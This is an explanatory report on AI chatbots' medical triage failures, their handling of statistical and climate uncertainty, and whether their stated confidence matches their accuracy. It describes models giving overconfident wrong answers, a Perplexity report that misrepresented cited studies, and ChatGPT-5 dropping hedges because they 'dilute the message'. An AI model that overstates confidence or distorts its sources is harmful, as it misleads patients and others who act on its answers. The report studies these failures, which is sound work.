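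Those 64 responses come from only four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In another test, with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the case. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

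ChatGPT Health's explanations show how it misread correct data. In one asthma vignette, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a rising level can mean that they are tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also sometimes recognised "mild" or "early" diabetic ketoacidosis but treated it like ordinary high blood sugar, although the researchers say the condition is an emergency by definition.

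Adding measurements raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. For example, a negative throat swab led to the correct advice that a patient with a sore throat stay at home. But in the emergencies, under-triage was more common with measurements than without (56% against 47%), although this difference could easily be due to chance.

Normal results had a more worrying effect on a vignette about a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette included no laboratory results, but in none when normal blood tests were added. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so accurate but irrelevant data had removed the warning. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

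### How much the exam format explains

Ramaswamy's team tested ChatGPT Health in an exam format. It had to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and give a confidence score, and it could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much these rules contributed to the result.

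In the first study, the researchers wrote their own version of the asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. Three models from OpenAI and Google recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation largely corrected the models' triage.

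Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after their second study did not support it. This time they tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original vignettes. A language model also rewrote each case as a patient might put it, keeping the same facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Appropriate urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
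|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with all the exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the emergencies, the models did worst when they answered in free text, which is closest to how people use a chatbot, so the exam format did not make them worse here. But the 50% partly reflects the scoring. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory values, the typical reply told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two language models had to convert this reply into a single answer letter, and they often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". When the triage models had to pick the letter themselves, they chose the emergency department in all 12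 runs.

About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model did not have. A doctor would ask, wait for the answer and then decide, but these tests ended after the first reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider such a reply a reasonable first turn, and the doctor who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 replies as safe. The advice works only if the patient reads to the end, owns the right meter and understands the result. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, people often did not use a correct suggestion in their final answer, so a reply that a doctor rates as safe may be less safe when a frightened person has to act on it.

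The 52% rate did not hold for language models in general, but the asthma case remains a problem. When the vignette gave only symptoms, most responses in every format recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, as did 15 of ChatGPT Health's 16 responses in the original test. However, the reviewing doctor doubted that a patient who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler needed an emergency department. Either all the models make the same dangerous mistake, or the answer key was too strict. The ketoacidosis case with laboratory values is clearer, because all six models identified the emergency every time in every format.

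Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which in January ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. They also used only the plain version of each vignette. In the original data, ChatGPT Health got three of the four emergencies right on those versions, so some of its other failures may come from the added details, such as a friend's reassurance, or from variation between runs. The replication did not examine the crisis banner, so it gives no reason to doubt that finding.

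*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on breathing problems and found less under-triage than Ramaswamy did. ChatGPT-5.5 judged 4.7% of cases less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. The cases differ from Ramaswamy's, so the lower rates do not prove that models have improved. The differences between the three chatbots do show that the choice of chatbot can matter a good deal to someone who is short of breath.

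### Individual cases of harm

The Seattle man who died of leukaemia was Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist without training in cancer medicine. He did eventually start treatment, which short accounts, including the one in Scientific American, leave out. An essay by his son Ben, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026), and a New York Times article, republished as The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), give longer accounts.

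Riley had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which often progresses slowly. In August 2024, his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. Riley came to believe that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change into a more aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of the transformation in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or scans. To justify refusing treatment, Riley sent Marzbani a report from Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models and cites its sources.

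Ben Riley sent the report to two researchers whose work it cited. Both told his father to follow his oncologist's advice. One of them, David Bond, did not recognise his own study in the summary, thought that other citations were barely relevant, and found percentages that seemed made up. The studies were real and the father's test results were sound, but the report gave both the wrong meaning. The father often read the papers that chatbots cited, but lacked the training to see that they did not support the conclusion.

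He started treatment about a year after Marzbani had first recommended it. By then he was frail, and after a few infusions he asked for a break. He died in December 2025, and the official causes of death included leukaemia. The evidence that the report misled him is strong, but he might not have accepted treatment even without it, because decades of chronic illness had made him sceptical of doctors. Nobody knows how long he would have lived if he had started earlier. His son writes that he does not think AI killed his father, but believes it probably hastened his decline and added to his pain.

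Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) describes a published case report on a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about cutting out table salt. He replaced it with sodium bromide for three months and developed bromide poisoning. Doctors documented the poisoning, so this is firmer evidence of injury than a lawsuit.

By contrast, the claims of the Florida man with blood clots in his lungs remain allegations. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1609*, he says ChatGPT gave less serious explanations for his dizziness and pain and advised him to stay at home and keep still. If his account is accurate, that advice could have worsened his condition, because immobility is a risk factor for clots. In MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should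 use it as a substitute for medical care.

Futurism's *License to Kill* reports the case of Tierney, an Irish man whose sore throat and trouble swallowing turned out to be cancer of the oesophagus. He told the Mail that ChatGPT "probably" delayed his getting serious attention. He said its answer was statistically quite likely, but wrong in his case. A doctor can make the same mistake, because common illnesses explain most sore throats, but a doctor who sees the patient again can notice that the symptoms have not gone away.

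Assuming that a patient has a common illness also fails people with rare ones, some of whom credit a chatbot with their diagnosis. In WBHM's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'*, Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, says he often hears of chatbots identifying the symptoms that distinguish a rare condition from a common one. He had found his own doctors "really good at horses", meaning common illnesses, after the medical saying that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras.

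## How the uncertainty in the data reaches a non-expert

A figure can be uncertain even when a chatbot retrieves and interprets it correctly. In October 2019, Britain's statistical office reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. The new figure was a survey estimate with an uncertainty range of 3.7% to 4.1%. That range includes the old rate, so unemployment may not have risen. This uncertainty comes from the survey, so a better chatbot could not remove it.

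A reader may also doubt whether the chatbot's answer is right, since the model may have taken the figure from the wrong row or year. Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy is separate from how precise the survey was. A chatbot can copy a very rough estimate perfectly or misquote an exact count. If it writes "roughly 3.9%", the reader can't tell whether "roughly" refers to the survey's imprecision or to a figure the model may have recalled incorrectly. The reader needs to see the range to judge the survey's precision, and to check the source to find out whether the chatbot reported the figure correctly.

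Uncertainty in the data takes different forms. Surveys have sampling error, because a different sample would have given a slightly different result. Climate projections come as ranges, because climate models give different results and nobody knows future emissions. Medical tests flag some healthy people as ill. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the evidence behind it, such as a survey that few people answered. A range can express how imprecise a number is, but weak evidence usually needs a sentence of explanation, which is easy to leave out of a short chat answer.

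### Ranges and trust

Experts often leave uncertainty out because they fear that people will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with four online experiments on 4,249 people and one experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third replaced the range with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

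On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty shown, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance in this experiment, though a slight effect remained when the researchers combined all four experiments. The vague sentence lowered trust more, probably because it gave readers a reason to doubt the number without indicating how far off it might be. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty in migration figures.

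Single hedging words had almost no effect on how uncertain readers thought a figure was. When an article said that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000", readers thought the figure no more uncertain than did readers who saw the plain number. The range was 17,000 to 215,000, so the fall might have been much smaller or nearly twice as large as reported. The word "around" was similarly ineffective in the migration experiment. A chatbot that shortens "between 17,000 and 215,000" to "around 116,000" therefore removes the uncertainty for most readers, even though the sentence is still technically cautious.

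In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a live article each saw the unemployment rate of 3.9% either alone, with the word "estimated", or with "estimated" and the range. Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the test early in the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They told participants that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some participants also saw the range, 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague sentence about the uncertainty. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

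These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to show ranges, but they measure trust, not understanding. Kerr and colleagues also ran a British study in which some people read a forecast of 591 deaths a day and others read the same forecast with its range of 371 to 1,081. Both groups considered the number about equally uncertain. Many readers may have trusted the forecast just as much with the range because they ignored it. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.

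A layperson may therefore need to be told what a range means for their question. "The rate is 3.9%, give or take 0.2, so it may not have changed since last time" is more useful than the upper and lower limits alone. A statistician would explain this in conversation. A chatbot could too, because unlike a printed table it can tailor its answer to the person's question, but none of these experiments tested a chatbot's answers.

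### What readers think "very likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses seven fixed phrases to express probability. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The panel chose words partly because its experts often can't agree on an exact number.

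In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people from a university community in Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Among people who saw the words without numbers beside them, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

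Some of this confusion came from double negatives. To get enough examples of the negative phrases, the researchers had rewritten several sentences this way, such as a statement that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But people also misread "very likely" in ordinary sentences.

Some participants could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. This helped only a little, perhaps because people saw no reason to look up a phrase they thought they understood. Putting the numerical definitions in the sentence itself worked better. The share of interpretations outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" dropped from 33% to 17%, which is still above the 10% limit.

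*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same problem across 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. It also made readings more consistent across languages, which matters for a chatbot that answers the same question in dozens of them.

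*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) suggests redefining the phrases to match ordinary usage. With definitions based on Americans' answers, about 40% of British and Australian readings fell in the right range, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions, so most readers would still misunderstand. The paper's other proposal, to print a range of numbers beside every phrase, is simpler for a chatbot to follow because it can write "very likely (more than 90%)" each time.

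### Thirty per cent of what?

People also misunderstand numerical probabilities. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. To a meteorologist, it means rain falls on about three in ten days with a forecast like this one. New York was the only city where a majority chose that meaning. People in the European cities tended to think it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

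Everyone had understood the number, but the forecasters had not said what it was 30% of. This ambiguity hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it matters more with medicines. Gigerenzer also describes a psychiatrist who told patients that a drug gave them a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. Some thought they would have problems in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist began saying instead that three to five out of every ten patients had such problems, and patients became less anxious about the drug.

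A chatbot can reproduce "30%" exactly from a leaflet and still not tell the reader which group the figure describes. If the leaflet names the group, the chatbot can easily include it, as in "30 out of 100 people who take this drug".

### One test result, worked out two ways

Naming the group helps most with test results, where the percentages refer to different groups. In the screening example from the previous section, 1% of the people tested have the disease. The test detects 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Someone tests positive and asks how likely they are to have the disease.

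Many people answer 90% or 95%. But the 90% describes people who are ill and the 95% describes people who are healthy, while the person asking belongs to neither group yet. They belong to the group that tested positive. With probabilities, the calculation divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

If 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of them and about 5% of everyone else, a person who tests positive has about a 15% chance of having the disease. Few people could work this out unaided or explain it to someone else. Gigerenzer recommends presenting the figures as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single starting group. Of 1,000 people, the 10 with the disease produce 9 positive results and the 990 without it produce about 50, so 9 of the roughly 59 people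 who test positive have the disease.

The arithmetic is the same, but the counts show how rare the disease is. A reader can see that the healthy group is so large that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are sick people.

In an experiment published in 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of this kind. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and colleagues later asked 160 gynaecologists what a positive mammogram meant. Only 21% picked the best of four answers, fewer than would be expected from guessing. After a training session on natural frequencies, 87% picked it.

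Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found an average success rate of about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people got the answer wrong. But people in those experiments had to work out the last step themselves, while a chatbot can give them the answer with the counts behind it, so they only have to follow the reasoning.

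Counts can also look more certain than they are. The 9 and the 50 depend on the assumption that 1% of people have the disease, a figure that is far too low for patients with typical symptoms. A doctor would base this figure on the patient's age, symptoms and family history. If a chatbot uses the figure for the general population instead, its explanation may be very clear but not apply to the patient.

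### How models put risk into words

People often ask for plain explanations, so chatbots have to turn numbers into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models do this. Each model received 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, supposedly from another program that predicted things such as floods, cancer or good restaurants. The centre of these values showed how likely the event was, and their spread showed how precise the prediction was. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

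The researchers scored whether models used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and deducted points from models that used only a few of the phrases. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1. It always chose the same phrase for the same input, and its wording varied little with the subject. Most of the other models were small enough to run on a personal computer, and several of them changed their wording with the subject, so the same probability could be described differently for a flood than for a restaurant.

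GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. Nearly all the models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the spread. Giving them the centre and the precision directly did not help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words rather than in the statistics.

The low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. All the predictions were also fairly precise. For a prediction centred on 55%, the loosest list ran from about 41% to 68% and the tightest from 52% to 58%. "Somewhat certain" is not obviously wrong for either, and unlike "very likely", it has no official definition. But a reader who gets the same phrase for both can't tell a rough prediction from a precise one. This test did not allow chatbots to give the range, but they could in ordinary use.

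GPT-5.4 chose likelihood phrases close to those of experts and the IPCC, with an average error of about 8 percentage points. But most people in the 24-country study did not read these phrases as the IPCC intended. If a model turns a 95% probability into "very likely", it follows expert usage, though many lay readers will take the phrase to mean something like 70%. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did not test how people understood the models' phrases.

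They also cite earlier research in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient like Weinstock, who read a list of diseases that included cancer, might be reassured to learn how small the risk was, even though leaving the number out may seem kind.

### From one study to everyone

A chatbot's summary can also leave out whom a study covered. Suppose a trial reports that a drug reduced heart attacks in 600 men aged 50 to 65. A chatbot summarises this as "the drug reduces heart attacks", and a 35-year-old woman reads it as advice that applies to her. The trial's result may be sound, but she can't tell from the summary that the trial included no women and nobody her age.

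Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning a general statement in the present tense without a word like "some" or "most". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate how widely 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests", which weakens the claim. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

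Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points narrower in scope than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. Both models also rated the statements as more credible than people did, ChatGPT-5 by one point. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may have certain patients in mind and assume that readers will too, while laypeople tend to read the sentence more broadly.

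The next question was which wording would best report a single statistically significant result about a treatment. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. In one answer, the stated reason was that hedging "can dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek's answers mostly matched the humans', so this habit is not common to all models.

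The ratings alone don't show that chatbots overgeneralise when they write, because rating is a different task from summarising and 50 runs of one model vary much less than 50 people do. But Peters and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models summarising scientific texts replaced qualified claims with generics. If models still do this, the two effects add up, because the model removes the qualifications and the layperson then reads the result more broadly than a scientist would.

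Stating a finding's limits need not make it less believable. Across all participants, the past-tense versions seemed slightly more credible than the generics and less widely applicable. "The drug reduced heart attacks in men aged 50 to 65" is only a few words longer than the generic, and it shows the 35-year-old woman that the researchers did not study anyone like her. "Might" was a poor alternative because many participants found it too vague. One wrote that nobody needs a study to say that something might work.

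### A local climate projection

A climate projection has several kinds of uncertainty at once, and a single number hides all of them. Suppose that a school wants to know how many days above 35°C to expect by the middle of the century, because its engineer recommends air conditioning for anything over 25 a year. It had 12 such days a year on average in recent decades. The projections in this invented example give the average number per year for 2036 to 2065:

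| Emissions | Lowest model | Middle model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall quickly | 15 | 19 | 24 |
| Stay high | 20 | 28 | 38 |

The head teacher asks a chatbot how many hot days there will be in 2050. The chatbot averages the two middle values, 19 and 28, rounds the result, and answers "about 24". That is below 25, so the school decides against air conditioning.

The table doesn't support this decision. None of the models goes above 25 days if emissions fall quickly, but even the middle model does if they stay high. The average of 24 describes neither future, and it isn't a best guess, because nobody has said that the two emissions paths are equally likely. The answer also turns a 30-year average into a forecast for one year. Even if the average is 24, some summers will have far more hot days, and those are the summers when pupils fall ill.

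A climate adviser would probably start by asking how long the building has to last and how much it would cost to add cooling later. If adding it later is cheap, the school can wait. If it means rebuilding the roof, the school may want to prepare for 38 days now. The adviser might also warn that the actual number could fall outside the range of 15 to 38, because climate models share some weaknesses and could all be wrong in the same direction.

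The chatbot can give most of this, including the range, in a short answer: "The average would be 15 to 24 days a year if emissions fall quickly and 20 to 38 if they stay high, compared with 12 now."

Models have made several of these mistakes in tests. In *Question Answering in Climate Adaptation for Agriculture* (Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), three models answered 50 questions about farming in a changing climate, once from memory and once with access to projections, weather records and research papers. Thirteen climate experts judged the 300 answers. All three models confused individual years with averages over a longer period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 25 to 30 hot days a year by 2050 but did not give the current number, so a farmer could not tell whether this was a change. Other answers used the technical names of emissions scenarios without explaining them.

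With access to the data, the models' answers scored higher for accuracy but were harder to read. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that a region would get warmer but not by how much. The experts gave only two of the 300 answers full marks, although they often disagreed, particularly about accuracy. The models date from 2024. The experts did not score how well the answers conveyed uncertainty, so the study doesn't show how often a range in the data was left out of an answer.

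*S2SSERVICEBENCH* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scored how well newer models handled uncertainty in real forecasts for the coming weeks and months. The models received forecast maps, many of which marked how confident the forecasters were, and had to write guidance for people who plan for droughts, storms and other hazards. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models overall, usually stayed close to the evidence. Its score for handling uncertainty was 4.8 out of 5 in guidance on temperature, but 0.3 in guidance on extreme rainfall and zero in longer-term planning for storms outside the tropics.

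The model could score this low even when it took the uncertainty on the map into account. A high score required explaining how the planned action should change if the forecast turned out wrong, which is harder than repeating a range. In the storm plans, the model also scored zero for practical steps and timing, so the required report format may have partly caused the low scores. Another language model did the grading. Still, planners need advice on what to change if the forecast is wrong, and a model that handled this well for temperature often failed to provide it for storms.

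Asking a chatbot directly about the uncertainty may not help. When Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to the data and asked it "How accurate are climate projections", it looked up and listed projections for several regions but did not answer the question.

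## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

Suppose a chatbot tells a café owner that her town's unemployment rate is "very likely 4.2%". "Very likely" refers to the chance that the chatbot has given her the right figure, not to the survey's margin of error. How much she relies on the figure depends on three quantities that often differ.

Researchers can estimate internal confidence from the model itself. If they have access to its next-word probabilities, they can compare the probability of "4.2" with those of other figures. Otherwise, they can ask the same question ten times. If six of the replies give 4.2%, internal confidence in that figure is about 60%. Stated confidence is what the reply expresses, in words or as a percentage. Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right.

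The café owner's chatbot might have an internal confidence of 60% and still write "very likely". After reading three well-organized paragraphs of explanation, she might feel 95% sure. The internal figure can be misleading too. If many web pages repeated last year's rate, the model may give that rate every time it is asked, even if it has since changed.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared internal and stated confidence in 23 versions of freely available models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages. The models therefore lost some of their internal information when they had to express their confidence. Without answer options, which is closer to how people use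 a chatbot, the internal probabilities did slightly worse than the hedges, because the probabilities partly measured how natural the wording was. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. The same test works for a language model. If it gives 100 answers and states 95% confidence in each, but only 80 are right, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

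Models state different confidence for different answers, so researchers sort the answers into groups, such as those stated at 90% to 100%, and find the gap in each group. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |a − c|

For each group, n is the number of answers, a is the share that were right and c is the average stated confidence. N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. If the same model also gave 100 answers at 60% confidence and 65 were right, the gap in that group would be 5 points, and the overall error would be:

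(100 ÷ 200) × 15 + (100 ÷ 200) × 5 = 10 points, or 0.10

A perfectly calibrated model may still be of little use. If a model is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the user can't tell which fifth of the answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were assigned at random.

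### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models with a measure that covers both properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer stated at 95% adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are costly. A person who guessed blindly among four options and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

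The 200 questions covered physical reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model and one of Google's newest in the test, did worst, at 0.367.

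Models' stated confidence has come closer to their accuracy since then, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In July, the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident.

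A model can be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol simple questions about charts. Its stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. On harder questions, which required finding and combining facts from several financial documents, its stated confidence was still about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol on the document questions but underconfident on the chart questions, where it stated 89.3% confidence and was also right 97.1% of the time.

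The document task had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. But a patient who uploads a year of medical records is asking for something closer to the document task than the chart task. If that patient has seen "98% sure" next to several correct answers to simple questions, the same number will look just as trustworthy next to an answer to a harder one.

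### Rare and dangerous cases

A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident on the questions where errors matter most. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 health questions and states 95% confidence every time. Of these, 980 concern minor complaints, and it gets 941 right. The other 20 concern emergencies, and it gets 9 right. In total, 950 of the 1,000 answers (95%) are right, so the calibration error is zero. But only 45% of the answers about emergencies are right, so the chatbot is overconfident on those by 50 percentage points.

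*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to sort texts into categories. Jev's median calibration error across tasks was 0.157, while three recent Claude models had medians of about 0.07. On a task about empathy, Jev's error was 0.538, so a user who looked only at its median would not know to distrust its stated confidence on that task.

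The most worrying evidence about emergencies comes from *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases, written as messages from the person affected or someone close to them. Each message contained all the facts needed to judge the urgency, so the chatbot did not need to ask questions. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency and rate its confidence.

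In 23 of the 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Their confidence was high in all 23, as it was in 95.6% of the study's 1,665 ratings, so readers could learn almost nothing from the rating. The written reasons were more informative. The chatbots often wrote that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified waiting because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. A psychiatrist could have spotted the flaw in that reasoning, but it would probably have reassured a worried relative.

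The chatbots reported high confidence but chose the intended level of urgency only 53% of the time. This mismatch is less severe than it appears, because 97% of their errors overstated the urgency and the clinicians who rated the same cases agreed with one another only 63% of the time. The study attached no percentage to "high", so nobody can calculate a calibration error from it. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier. These limits don't affect the main problem, which is that the confidence rating did not separate the missed emergencies from the recognised ones.

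### Right once and right every time

When people can't rely on a model's stated confidence, they may expect its next answer to be right because its last several were. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how far this expectation holds for the newest models. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked each question six times.

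On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models would do this 85.8% of the time on average. Small differences between models on a single try became large on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on one try, but would get all 16 answers right only 63.0% of the time.

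These rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results apply most directly to people who photograph a laboratory report or upload a chart. The results also show that a model's success on one question is weak evidence that it will succeed on a very similar one. Among the 12 best models, in most of the sets with any failure, only one of the four questions caused trouble.

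A layperson can try to gauge a model's internal confidence by asking the same question again, but this exposes only some of these errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in accuracy came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and the other half from questions it got wrong all six times. On this test, repeating a question was least useful with the most accurate model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and allowing it four tries at each question raised this only to 97.9%. It made nearly all of its remaining mistakes repeatedly. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four tries raised the share of correct answers from 68.7% to 83.6%.

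Most wrong answers came without a warning. Another language model, used to label the failures, found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second labelling model gave lower figures for all three companies but the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label the right answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether they are right or wrong.

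### What a model's hedges are worth

In the test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was good at finding a phrase for a probability that the researchers supplied, but a model isn't given a probability when it hedges its own answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared what such hedges mean to people with how often the answers containing them were right. Based on earlier studies of how people interpret probability words, they took "very likely" to mean about 85% to people. They then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct.

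The calculated accuracy was about 36% for answers containing "very likely" and 71% for those containing "I think", which people take to mean about 63%. In this test, a reader should have trusted "I think" more than "very likely", the opposite of what most people would do. The exact numbers are unreliable, though. The figure for "likely" was zero, probably because the calculation had few examples of the phrase, not because answers containing it were never right. The test also used GPT-4o, which is an old model.

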